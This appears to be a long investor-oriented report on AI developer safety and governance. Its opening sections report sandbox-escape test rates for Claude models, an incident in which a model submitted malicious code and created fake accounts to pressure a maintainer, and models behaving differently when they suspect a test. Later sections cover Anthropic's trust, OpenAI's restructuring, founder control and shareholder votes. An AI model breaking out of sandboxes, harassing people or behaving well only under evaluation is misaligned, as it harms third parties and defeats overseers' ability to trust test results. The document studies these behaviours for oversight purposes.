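Part of the evidence came from a test in which Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a model away from other systems, to see whether the model would take advantage. Mythos 5.2 used credentials (such as passwords) or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's "Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior" (November 2026).

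The fall from 39% is far too large to be chance, even if Anthropic ran only 50 scenarios per model. The difference between 3.1% and 3.3% is not meaningful unless the test was very large, because even with 1,000 scenarios per model, chance alone would usually produce a bigger gap. So the improvement had already happened by Opus 5.5 in September and persisted in Mythos 5.2.

There is also some reason to think the sandbox test reflects how models behave outside it. Mythos 5, which did so badly in the sandbox, also misbehaved in AISI's security tests in July. AISI had left internet access on, and in 9 of 43 runs the model took unauthorized actions that affected real people and organizations (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, 2026). In the worst case it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into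 accepting it.

Even at a rate of 3.1%, a business that gave the model 50 tasks with similar temptations would have about an 80% chance of at least one violation, if the tasks were independent. Most real tasks offer fewer temptations than a sandbox designed to provide them, but large customers run far more than 50 tasks.

### Why suspicion of a test weakens the result

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to detect that someone is testing it. *AI Testing Should Account for* (2025) compares the danger to the Volkswagen scandal, in which diesel cars detected emissions tests and polluted less during them. A language model may learn to recognize tests during training, without anyone programming it to, and O'Brien warns in *Evaluation Awareness* that some models then adjust their answers to look safer.

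AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in a UK government test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that the model's suspicion makes its behavior in real use harder to predict.

Some arithmetic shows how much this could matter. If s is the share of runs in which the model suspects a test, the overall rate of violations is

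s × (rate when suspicious) + (1 − s) × (rate when not suspicious)

In the worst case, the model never breaks the rules when it is suspicious, and all the violations come from the other runs. An overall rate of 3.1% would then hide these rates:

| Share of runs in which the model suspects a test | Violations in the remaining runs, at worst |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.1% |
| 43% | 5.4% |
| 75% | 12% |
| 96% | 78% |

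The 43% comes from Anthropic's own audit of the model, in which investigators examined its internal activity as well as its answers. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that this figure is the share of transcripts in which awareness of a test shaped a real choice. The 96% is a looser measure, because a model can consider that it might be in a test and still behave exactly as it otherwise would. Neither figure comes from the sandbox test, so the table shows only how wide the range of possibilities is.

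More frequent suspicion probably can't explain the whole improvement. The audit figure for Mythos 5.1 was 35%. If Mythos 5 was about as suspicious, and suspicion always prevented violations, a rise from 35% to 43% would have cut the violation rate only from 39% to about 34%. Either training made the newer model better behaved, or the newer model reacts differently when it suspects a test. Only the first would make it safer in real use. Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation accounts for newer Claude models' better results, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

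A model that suspects it is being tested may also behave worse. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on poor grounds, that its targets were part of a simulation. When AISI (2026) replayed the July incident and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the attack rate did not fall. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) therefore advises evaluators to treat bad behavior as important evidence even when the model seems to believe that nothing is real. Good behavior from a suspicious model deserves less weight, because the model may have behaved well only for the test.

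cheema points out that Anthropic reports how often the model suspects it is being tested but offers little or no estimate of how that suspicion changes its behavior. To estimate this, the company could compare violations in runs with and without suspicion. Researchers can also suppress the suspicion by altering the model's internal activity and see whether it behaves worse. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, notes that this has been tried on Mythos Preview and argues that outside evaluators need enough access to do it themselves. For now, Anthropic's result supports the claim that Mythos 5.2 breaks out less often than Mythos 5 in this kind of test, but a customer should not use 3.1% as a forecast for its own business.

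### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic filed its prospectus on October 26, two weeks before it released Mythos 5.2. By Nolan's count, risks take up about 94 of the prospectus's roughly 300 pages. The company warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside it share this concern. Its models write much of its code and do a growing part of its research, including safety research. Anthropic warned that a misaligned model could undermine that work or introduce weaknesses into future models.

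Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, accuses the company of "downplaying the danger quite a lot". He argues that, to sound like a normal company, Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and treats misalignment mostly as an ordinary technical problem. On his reading of the filing, Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company will lose to its rivals if that plan fails. If so, its business depends on an activity it lists as a danger.

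Mowshowitz was much kinder about Anthropic's August risk report, in which he found alarming information that the company did not have to disclose. His criticism of the prospectus is more credible because he does not object to everything Anthropic publishes.

The charge is fair about emphasis, but the prospectus does raise the possibility of human extinction, whereas Anthropic's safety reports rate the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as low. Both statements can be true, because the prospectus covers anything that might go wrong, including misuse and future models, while the rating in the safety reports covers misalignment in specific models. Dario Amodei's public estimate of 10% to 25% is broader still, covering AI in general.

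An investor therefore needs both kinds of document. The prospectus describes the possible harm to the business, including losses too large to insure. The safety reports contain test results that help a reader judge how serious a warning is. Neither gives the probability of a loss over a stated period and the size of that loss, which the investor most needs for a calculation like the one in the running example.

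### How outside ratings work

The Future of Life Institute published the fourth edition of its AI Safety Index in July 2026. It assesses nine companies using 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The institute collected public documents and surveyed the companies, five of which responded. Seven experts then graded each company in each area, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades.

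Anthropic scored highest, with 2.66 on a scale where an A is 4, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company got more than a D+ for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling very advanced AI.

The scores are more informative than the letter grades. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both received a C, but OpenAI was just short of a C+ and Google DeepMind barely avoided a C-. But small gaps mean little because the result depends on seven experts. If two of them had marked Google DeepMind one full grade higher throughout, it would have overtaken OpenAI. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how far the experts disagreed.

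The criteria also reflect the institute's own views. The institute assesses companies partly on whether they answered its survey and whether they endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until certain conditions are met. An investor who cares mainly about security failures should look at the grades for risk assessment and safety frameworks instead of the overall score.

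Even a flawless panel can grade only the evidence it has. The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, before the break-in at Hugging Face and before outsiders knew about the warning signs OpenAI's staff had seen in late May. On that evidence, OpenAI ranked first in risk assessment. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores do not certify how safely a model performs in use.

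It is unclear how many investors use the index. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had publicly traded shares when the index came out, so most funds could not have used it to choose between the two top companies. Since 2022, a coalition of investors has used a similar rating, the World Benchmarking Alliance's assessments of technology companies, to press for published AI principles. The Future of Life Institute also publishes the evidence behind the index's grades, which may help an analyst more than the grades do.

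### Ten questions for a developer

| Question | Answer that should worry the asker |
|---|---|
| What test result would stop your next release? | "We would look at the whole picture." |
| Who can overrule a failed test, and when did that last happen? | The executive in charge of the launch can, and nobody keeps a record. |
| Would your newest model have crossed the thresholds you used a year ago? | Yes, or nobody has checked. |
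| How does the model behave when it doesn't suspect a test? | "Just the same," with no experiment to support it. |
| Which models do your staff use that your safety reports leave out? | The most capable one. |
| What did outside evaluators ask to see that you refused? | "Nothing," although the evaluators describe their access as limited. |
| Could you have blocked or edited their findings? | Yes, and the evaluators may not reveal what changed. |
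| Who discovered your last serious incident, and how long after it began? | The victim did, several weeks later. |
| How did you search for similar incidents? | "We found no others," with no count of the records searched. |
| Which dangers in your safety reports are missing from what you tell investors? | Different teams write the two, and nobody has compared them. |

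## Checking who can overrule management at an AI developer

A safety framework may state which test result should stop a release, but executives who want to launch can ignore it unless somebody has the power to overrule them. Investors and customers can find out who has that power by checking a company's charter, prospectus and agreements with regulators for the answers to five questions. The table gives the answers for three developers. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of outside trustees that Anthropic created, and the OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit that controls OpenAI.

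| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who elects the directors? | The trust elects four and the founders effectively elect three | The Foundation elects all of them | Mark Zuckerberg |
| Who can remove them? | The trust for its four, the founders for the rest | The Foundation | Zuckerberg |
| Who can change the charter? | The board and the founders together, for most changes | The board and stockholders, with notice of major changes to two attorneys general | The board and Zuckerberg |
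| Who can stop a release? | Executives, or a majority of the board | Executives, the board or the Foundation's safety committee | Executives, or a board that Zuckerberg can replace |
| Who can sue over a public mission? | Stockholders with a large enough holding | Stockholders with a large enough holding, and the attorneys general | Nobody, because Meta has no such mission |

The analyst then imagines a dispute, for example one in which the chief executive wants to launch a model next week against the advice of safety staff, and works out what each party could do in turn, including resigning or withholding money, until one side has no options left. The analyst also checks how long each action would take, because a power that takes two months to use cannot stop a launch next week.

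### What the law asks of a public benefit corporation

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law. Their directors must balance the financial interests of stockholders, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in the charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

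Directors of a public benefit corporation can justify delaying a profitable model on the ground that the danger to the public was too great, while directors of an ordinary company have to defend the delay as good for stockholders in the long run. But the law does little to make directors of a public benefit corporation delay a dangerous model. Only stockholders can sue them for failing to balance stockholders' interests against the public's, and at a listed company those suing need to own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. The fund in the running example could sue because it holds $0.5 billion of the developer's shares, but a person harmed by a model could not sue on this ground.

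Even a stockholder with standing would probably lose. Courts must accept the directors' decision if they were informed, had no conflict of interest and chose something a sensible person could approve. A board that considered the danger for an hour and then approved the launch would usually meet this test. A company can also give up its public benefit corporation status. Since 2020, Delaware has required only board approval and a simple majority of votes for this, unless the charter requires more.

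In 2023, Anthropic conceded the main weakness of the public benefit corporation, which is that it allows directors to weigh the public's interests but does not make them accountable to the public. Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust to supply that accountability.

### Anthropic's trust and five classes of shares

Anthropic's shares separate ownership from control more thoroughly than those of most companies:

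| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | Yes | 49.9% of the general vote, shared among all holders |
| E | Employees other than the founders | No | Certain limited matters |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires it |
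| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | No | Elects four of the seven directors |

The founders decide by majority how to cast the Class F vote, so four of the seven can control it. If no majority agrees, the Class F vote splits the same way as the Class A votes (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Public stockholders therefore have real influence only when the founders are divided. Otherwise, according to the filing, they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

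Anthropic's founders each own about 240 million Class A shares, together roughly a tenth of the company. If they keep their pledge to give away 80% of their holdings, they will own about 2% and still have 50.1% of the general vote. Founders can lose their place in the group by leaving Anthropic, selling too many shares or being removed for cause, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a republished Reuters story. The special share lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

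The trust has seats for five trustees, who have no financial interest in Anthropic and choose their own successors. They serve renewable one-year terms, and Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that they must tell a board committee before appointing a new trustee. At the time of the offering, the trust had four trustees: the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. The original trustees in 2023 included Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher. Mowshowitz thinks the trust now looks like a body for general good governance rather than AI safety.

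### If the founders and the trust disagree about a release

If Anthropic's founders wanted to release a model that the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust thought too dangerous, the trustees could not forbid the launch. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that, under the prospectus, they have no authority over daily management or strategy. They do have a broad right to ask the company for information, as the trust's lawyers explained when Anthropic introduced it (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*). The charter in force before the offering also required Anthropic to warn them of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

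The trustees would have to work through their directors. If all four agreed, they could outvote the other three and order a delay, and they could replace the chief executive if he refused. If one of the four hesitated, the trust could remove that director. But Zinner reports that filling one of the trust's four seats requires an additional approval, so the trust can fill only three alone, the same number as the founders.

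An empty seat would matter even more. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that one of the trust's four seats was vacant in early October, and that the charter at the time let the chief executive break a tie. A board split three against three would then have approved the launch. Before relying on the trust, an investor should check whether it has filled every seat and whether the charter still contains the tie-break.

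The trust's directors might also give in to financial pressure. In *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) advises investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. The trustees cannot profit from a launch, but companies often pay directors in shares, and directors with large holdings would lose money from a delay. Investors can look up those holdings in the company's annual filings.

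The founders cannot dismiss the trust's directors, but they may be able to overrule the trust itself. When Anthropic set up the trust, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change its powers without the trustees' consent, and the required majority rose as the trust gained seats. The share offering changed who could form such a majority. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if employees join them, apparently through the employees' Class E shares. Public stockholders cannot overrule it against the founders' wishes in any general vote, because they have less than half of the votes.

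The trust would therefore probably win the first week of the dispute if its four directors stayed united, but the founders could win a longer dispute with enough support from staff. How long the trust could hold out depends on the majorities required and on whether holders can sign a written consent overnight or must wait for a meeting. An investor should check the charter and the trust agreement for both. In October, loops complained that the trust agreement was still unpublished.

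The founders might instead want to hold back a model while the trust's four directors want the revenue. Those directors could again outvote the others, but they would struggle to launch a model over the objections of the people who built it.

### OpenAI after October 2025

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and could not simply hand its assets to investors. When it turned its business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025, it first negotiated conditions with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities. The main ones were:

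- The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require precautions, including a halt to a release that OpenAI's own thresholds would allow.
- The committee's chair must sit on the Foundation's board but not on the company's.
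- The attorneys general receive advance notice of significant changes in governance.

These rules are stricter than Anthropic's in several ways. Anthropic's directors may weigh safety against profit, while OpenAI's must disregard profit on safety questions. OpenAI's committee can also stop a release directly, without first replacing directors. Two public officials can act if the Foundation neglects its duties, whereas the agreement governing Anthropic's trust gives enforcement rights to the company and to long-standing stockholders with large enough holdings.

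The people who hold these powers are less independent than the rules suggest. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reports that nearly every director of the Foundation also sits on the company's board. If Sam Altman wanted to release a model and the committee refused, he could appeal to the Foundation's directors, most of whom already work with him on the company's board. They might replace members of the committee, although the attorneys general could then intervene. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September, but its own managers announced and defended the decision, so it does not settle how such a dispute would end.

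The conditions could also change. Jesse Fried of Harvard Law School told Gioino in June that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to relax them if its structure made it hard to list on the stock market. OpenAI has since postponed its listing to 2027, so investors should watch for such a request.

### Founder control at Meta and Alphabet

Zuckerberg owns less than 15% of Meta but has about 60% of the votes, because his shares carry ten votes each and the public's carry one. He can replace any director who opposes him and defeat any proposal from other shareholders. If he decided to release a dangerous model, the board could object, but only regulators, courts or his own staff could stop him for long.

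Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold about half of Alphabet's votes through shares that carry extra votes. Neither is its chief executive, so together they can overrule management, which nobody can do at Meta. They have no legal duty to use that power for the public's benefit, and other shareholders could do little if they chose not to use it.

Anthropic's founders have a more secure majority than either, because their 50.1% stays fixed no matter how many shares they sell or the company issues. But that majority gives them only three board seats, and no single founder controls it.

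Investors accept founder control partly because they want to own the companies that insist on it. Lichtenberg cites finance professor Jay Ritter's figures that 41% of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Since 1980, technology companies with more than one class have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, while those with one class trailed by 2.4 points. This doesn't show that founder control raises returns, because only the founders of the most promising companies can demand it.

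### The dismissal of Sam Altman

The main test of a board's power over an AI developer came at OpenAI in November 2023. The nonprofit's six-member board chose its own successors and controlled the business completely. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no seat or vote on it. On November 17, four of the directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive and also a director, and said that he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

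The directors had the power to dismiss Altman, and no investor could vote to reverse the dismissal. But the board gave almost no details, so staff had little reason to trust the decision. Microsoft offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who followed him. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 or so employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, Gioino reports. They included the interim chief executive whom the board had just appointed, and one of the four directors who had voted for the dismissal. Altman returned after four days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board (Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

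OpenAI's board could choose the chief executive, but it couldn't make anyone work for that person. The company's value lay mostly in its researchers, who were free to leave, and in its access to computers, which Microsoft supplied. Microsoft also already had rights to use OpenAI's technology. Many employees were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at around $86 billion, and the crisis threatened that sale.

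People still disagree about whether this was a dispute over safety. Gioino reports that safety concerns contributed to the dismissal. A law firm later reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI's new board. It blamed a breakdown in trust and concluded that the old board had not acted out of concern about product safety. The episode is therefore better evidence of who had power at OpenAI than of how its staff would react to a clear warning about a dangerous model. Employees who feared the model themselves might side with the board.

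Anthropic's trust could face the same problem if its directors dismissed a founder. Staff might leave with the founders, and several suppliers would have a strong interest in the outcome. Zinner notes that five of the seven companies that bought shares privately alongside the public offering already sold Anthropic chips or computing, and that suppliers have contractual rights over some of its financing. There is no evidence that they have used these rights to press Anthropic. The company has far more money of its own than OpenAI did in 2023. It expected to keep about $117 billion from its share sales, while $70.7 billion of its commitments fell due within a year. A supplier would therefore have less influence than Microsoft had if it threatened to withhold financing, but it might have just as much if it threatened to withhold computers.

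### Fried and Reiter on Ben & Jerry's

In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) argue that "guardians", people with the power to override investors for the sake of a mission, can harm both the investors and the mission. Their main example is the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's.

When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to let a board of independent directors protect the brand's social mission. Those directors chose their own successors, and Unilever could not easily remove them. In July 2021, despite Unilever's objections, they announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the license of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. Consumers organized boycotts, and several US states sold almost $1 billion of pension investments. Gioino reports that Unilever's shares fell 8% in the first week and more than a fifth over six months, cutting its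 market value by $20 billion to $26 billion.

The directors did not get what they wanted either. In 2022, Unilever gave the Israeli company the permanent right to sell Ben & Jerry's in Israel and the territories it controls. Unilever later separated its whole ice cream business from the group, so the directors could no longer impose costs on Unilever.

The investors' losses are easy to overstate. Ben & Jerry's accounted for only about 2% of Unilever's sales, and the six-month fall overlaps with Unilever's unpopular bid for GlaxoSmithKline's consumer health business, which became public in January 2022. The 8% drop in the first week is closer to the event, but it could also reflect other news. The harm to the mission is better documented, because Unilever did exactly what the directors had tried to prevent.

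Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI. The directors who distrusted Altman lost their seats, he kept his job, and prominent safety researchers later left. Two former executives, Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, founded AI companies without guardians. But Fried and Reiter have only three companies to draw on, and they consider one of them, Anthropic, untested. Scholars could also miss companies whose guardians quietly persuade managers to change a plan, because no scandal would result.

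Their argument also depends on which investors they have in mind. In the running example, a guardian who forced the developer to accept the delay would leave its shareholders slightly worse off but benefit the diversified fund, which has far more to lose in the rest of its portfolio. A guardian can therefore harm a company's shareholders as a group while helping many of the funds among them.

### Whether a removable guardian is worth having

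Fried and Reiter preferred Anthropic's arrangement to OpenAI's because a supermajority of investors could end the trust. Fried told Gioino that this "kill switch" would make the trustees back down before they went too far, so they could influence decisions only within limits that investors would tolerate.

Critics of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust see stockholders' power over it as a defect. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objects that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. A follow-up, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, identifies the charter's voting thresholds for changing the trust but maintains the original concerns. If trustees give way whenever investors are angry enough to remove them, they offer little protection when a safe decision would be very expensive, which is when protection matters most.

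The strength of this objection depends on the majority required. If ending a trust takes 75% of investors' votes, the trustees can defy investors holding nearly three-quarters of the votes. Organizing a vote may also take weeks, which could give the trustees enough time to delay one release while evaluators retest the model, but not to run the company for years against its owners' wishes.

Fried praised the kill switch in June, before Anthropic's October filing revealed the new role of founders and employees. If Mowshowitz is right about that role, outside investors are less of a threat to the trust, and the people it is meant to restrain are more of one. The founders would need the support of employees, who understand the models better than outside investors do. But employees also own shares, and in 2023 OpenAI's staff backed their chief executive almost unanimously.

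### Tallarita on the limits of corporate governance

In December 2023, Board Agenda summarized the broader lessons that Roberto Tallarita, also of Harvard Law School, drew from the OpenAI crisis. He argued that a company serious about a social purpose has to limit the power of both its investors and its executives, but that nobody had yet designed a structure that reliably resists pressure for profit. In his view, independence from investors is not enough, because an independent director may still have no reason to work hard for the public. Directors also need incentives to pursue the social goal, and perhaps outside scrutiny of their decisions.

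Tallarita also recommends directors with more "cognitive distance" from the people who build AI, meaning they see its risks differently. He suspected that OpenAI's old board had too many AI experts for this, and that the business figures who replaced them might be no better. This may conflict with the need for directors who can understand a safety report. A board could try to meet both needs by combining members from other dangerous industries, such as aviation, with a few technical experts who have never worked for the company.

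He thinks the best hope for private governance is to make safety profitable, so that directors do not have to fight investors over it. For catastrophic risks, he considers even good corporate governance a temporary measure and argues that governments must take over. Once an AI system is out of control, a board may be too late to shut it down. He returned to Anthropic's structure in November 2026, in a conversation about what would make a safety commitment last when it conflicts with profit (Frazier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*).

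The conditions on OpenAI are a small step toward the public control that Tallarita wants, since they let state officials enforce a private company's safety promises. But the attorneys general could impose them only because OpenAI had started as a charity. Anthropic, Meta and Alphabet have always been businesses, so a government that wanted similar powers over them would need a new law.

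## Using votes, dialogue and capital to influence AI companies

Outside shareholders cannot outvote the founders of Meta, Alphabet or Anthropic. They can still set terms for new investment, question directors, publish their objections and lobby for laws, though how hard they try depends on what they stand to gain.

### The case for pressure from diversified owners

In *Externalities and the Common Owner* (2020), the law professor Madison Condon argued that a diversified owner has a financial reason to make one company reduce the harm it does to others. Her main example was climate change. An oil company that cuts production loses profit, but a fund that also owns shares in thousands of businesses exposed to floods and heat may gain more than it loses.

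Jeffrey Gordon of Columbia Law School made a narrower argument in *Systematic Stewardship* (2022). Diversification already protects an index fund from the failure of any one company, so its manager gains little by trying to improve companies one at a time. The manager can serve clients best by working to reduce the risk that the whole market falls, which diversification doesn't remove. A bank that takes more risk may raise its own share price while making a financial crisis more likely, so a diversified shareholder should oppose the risk even if it benefits the bank.

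An AI developer can be in the same position as the bank. In the running example, delaying the next model leaves the developer $1 billion worse off and the $100 billion fund about $99 million better off. Eleven such funds would together gain more than the developer loses, while owning only about 1% of it. In principle, they could pay the developer to wait and still make money.

### Why most of them do little

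Each of the eleven funds would do better still if the other ten paid. Every other diversified investor would also benefit without contributing.

The incentive is even weaker for a company that manages other people's money. In *Index Funds and the Future of Corporate Governance* (2019), Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst argued that index managers spend too little on stewardship because they bear its cost while their clients, and their competitors' clients, get nearly all the benefit. Suppose a manager runs the $100 billion fund for a fee of 0.05% a year. If the manager won the delay, the fund's $99 million gain would add about $50,000 a year to its fees, which would not pay for one analyst. Bebchuk and Hirst also thought managers have reasons to defer to executives, whose companies may be clients.

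UAO Research points out that this shows the incentive is weak but does not prove that every large owner neglects the work. The objection applies less to a pension fund that invests its own money, because its members keep the whole gain.

Roberto Tallarita's *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy* (2023) criticizes the theory itself, again using climate change. A global share portfolio reflects only part of the harm, since many of the people at risk live in countries with small stock markets. Index funds cannot influence many polluters because those companies are private or have a controlling owner. The same manager may also run funds with conflicting interests.

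These objections apply to AI too. Deaths and lost jobs affect a portfolio's value only if they reduce profits, and replacing workers might increase profits. OpenAI is still private, and founders control several of its rivals. The same manager may run a technology fund that would gain from an early launch and a world index fund that would gain from a delay, and it owes loyalty to the clients of both. Diversified owners can therefore put useful pressure on a developer, but they are not a substitute for the public.

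### Terms in private funding rounds

Investors have the most bargaining power before a developer goes public, because the developer needs large sums from a few of them and can negotiate each contract. When SoftBank agreed in 2025 to lead a $40 billion investment in OpenAI, the terms allowed the total to fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI restructured in October.

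An investor could write safety conditions into a contract, just as SoftBank used one to seek a more conventional company. The investor could hold back half of its money until outside evaluators had finished an agreed assessment, or require the developer to report serious incidents to investors within a few days. A pension fund that invests through a venture capital firm would have to put such conditions in its agreement with that firm.

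A developer can turn down strict terms if another investor offers easier ones. Investors' special rights also usually end when a company goes public. OpenAI plans to go public in 2027, so investors have little time left, although weak demand in its current fundraising strengthens their position.

### Dialogue and voting policies

Once a company has listed, most large investors prefer private conversations to public disputes. Directors can speak more freely in private, and an investor can ask about a problem before deciding how to vote. But outsiders can rarely tell whether a conversation changed anything.

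The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative conducted 60 interviews and held six roundtables with 62 institutional investors from 12 countries in Europe, North America and Asia. It asked which real-world aims investors could pursue, how they could achieve them and what help they would need. Most participants worked on stewardship of listed shares. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had listed when the study appeared in April 2026, so most of these specialists had no shares in either company to vote.

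Railpen's *Achieving effective AI governance* (2025) helps investors prepare for such conversations. Its framework covers who oversees AI, how AI fits the company's strategy, how the company finds and manages harm, and what it reports publicly. Railpen advises investors to identify the holdings most exposed to AI, question those companies first, and consider lobbying for better rules. In 2026, Railpen turned the framework into a benchmarking tool and tried it on the companies whose shares it actively manages. It found that they had adopted AI faster than they had developed ways to govern it.

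Railpen focused on short- and medium-term risks because it considers AI's long-term capabilities "virtually unknown". Its questions would therefore be more useful to a fund examining a bank's use of chatbots than to one examining a developer's plans for preventing a catastrophe.

The campaign group Majority Action's *AI Stewardship in Motion* (2026) found no explicit mention of AI in the voting policies of the 25 largest US asset managers or the 25 largest US public pension funds. Meanwhile, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo have replaced the outside firms that advised them on votes with internal AI systems.

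Two smaller public funds, in San Francisco and Vermont, do have AI policies, under which they may vote against directors if poor oversight of AI has materially harmed shareholders. Such a policy might never apply to a harm that falls mainly on outsiders, and in a catastrophe it would apply too late. Railpen's policy is broader because it allows Railpen to oppose a director over "egregious social impact" combined with inadequate governance, but it still depends on evidence of past harm.

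The largest managers also have a legal reason for caution. In February 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, warned that investors with more than 5% of a company could lose their simplified reporting status if they tied their votes for directors to demands for change. BlackRock and Vanguard briefly suspended meetings with companies while they studied the guidance.

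### The votes at Meta and Alphabet

A shareholder proposal is a request, usually for a report or a change in governance, that is put to a vote of all shareholders. Most American proposals are advisory, so a board can ignore one even if a majority supports it, though shareholders may then vote against the board's directors.

The most popular AI proposal at Meta's annual meeting on May 27, 2026 won 10.2% of the vote, with 503.7 million votes for and 4,446.9 million against, according to the official counts in Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). The proposal was for a report on the risks to the company and to public welfare from improper use of outside data in AI, according to PRI's *Report on AI Data Usage Oversight at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*. UAO Research reported that an AI proposal won about 27%, but the *Current Report* shows that this figure was for an annual vote on executive pay.

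In its proxy statement, the document that companies send to shareholders before a vote, Meta (2026) put Mark Zuckerberg's share of the voting power at 60.8%. If he opposed the AI proposal and every share voted, outsiders cast 39.2% of the votes, and the proposal won 10.2/39.2, or 26%, of theirs. But many outsiders did not vote, so Zuckerberg's 3,418.9 million votes made up about 69% of those cast for or against. Removing them gives a better estimate of outside support:

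503.7 / (503.7 + 4,446.9 − 3,418.9) = 33%

In *Meta AGM Results*, the pseudonymous blogger Mr. CorpGov made the same adjustment for every item on the ballot. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) made a similar adjustment for Alphabet's June 5 meeting by removing the ten-vote shares, almost all of which insiders hold. Both calculations assume that the insiders voted all their shares as the board recommended.

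| Proposal | Support, all votes | Support among outsiders, estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Meta: report on data used in AI | 10.2% | 33% |
| Meta: data protection in AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21% |
| Meta: annual vote on executive pay | 27.1% | 87% |
| Alphabet: report on data used in AI | 12.2% | 38% |
| Alphabet: report on AI misinformation | 9.3% | 29% |
| Alphabet: AI oversight in the audit committee's charter | 3.7% | 12% |
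| Alphabet: one vote per share | 31.1% | 96% |

Founder control explains why the proposals on pay and voting rights failed, but not why the AI proposals did. Outside shareholders were willing to defy the founders on pay and voting rights, but they cast about two-thirds of their votes against even the most popular AI proposals. UAO Research notes that at IBM, which has no controlling founder, a proposal on AI bias got 2.4% of the vote in April.

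The results are also weak evidence of investors' views on catastrophic risk, because none of these proposals focused on it. The request to put AI oversight in the audit committee's charter came closest and was the least popular AI proposal in the table. Some investors may have objected to a proposal's sponsor rather than its subject. Boardroom Alpha (2026) lists the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative advocacy group, as the sponsor of Meta's data proposal, and the same group sponsored Alphabet's.

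A shareholder proposal can sometimes have an effect without passing. Alphabet created a risk and compliance committee in October 2025, which met once that year, and later cited the committee as a reason to reject the proposal on AI oversight. Shareholder pressure may have contributed to the decision to create the committee, but the timing alone does not show that it did.

Founders' votes can also keep a proposal off later ballots. Under the SEC's current rules, a company can usually leave out a proposal that shareholders have recently voted on twice if it got less than 15% of the vote the second time. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* predicts that the data proposal will qualify again in 2027, but the proposal got only about 12% in both 2025 and 2026. Alphabet could try to exclude it, even though more than a third of outside votes supported it.

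### Amazon, Microsoft and votes against directors

Amazon's shareholders also rejected every outside proposal in May 2026. Barchart's *Amazon.com Shareholders Back Board as Jassy Touts AI, AWS Growth* lists requests for reports on data centers and climate commitments, and Quartr's *Amazon (AMZN) AGM 2026 summary* (2026) adds one on workers' input on AI. A data-center proposal won 23.2% of the vote the year before, according to *Amazon 2025 shareholder proposals* (2025) from ICCR, a coalition of religious and other investors.

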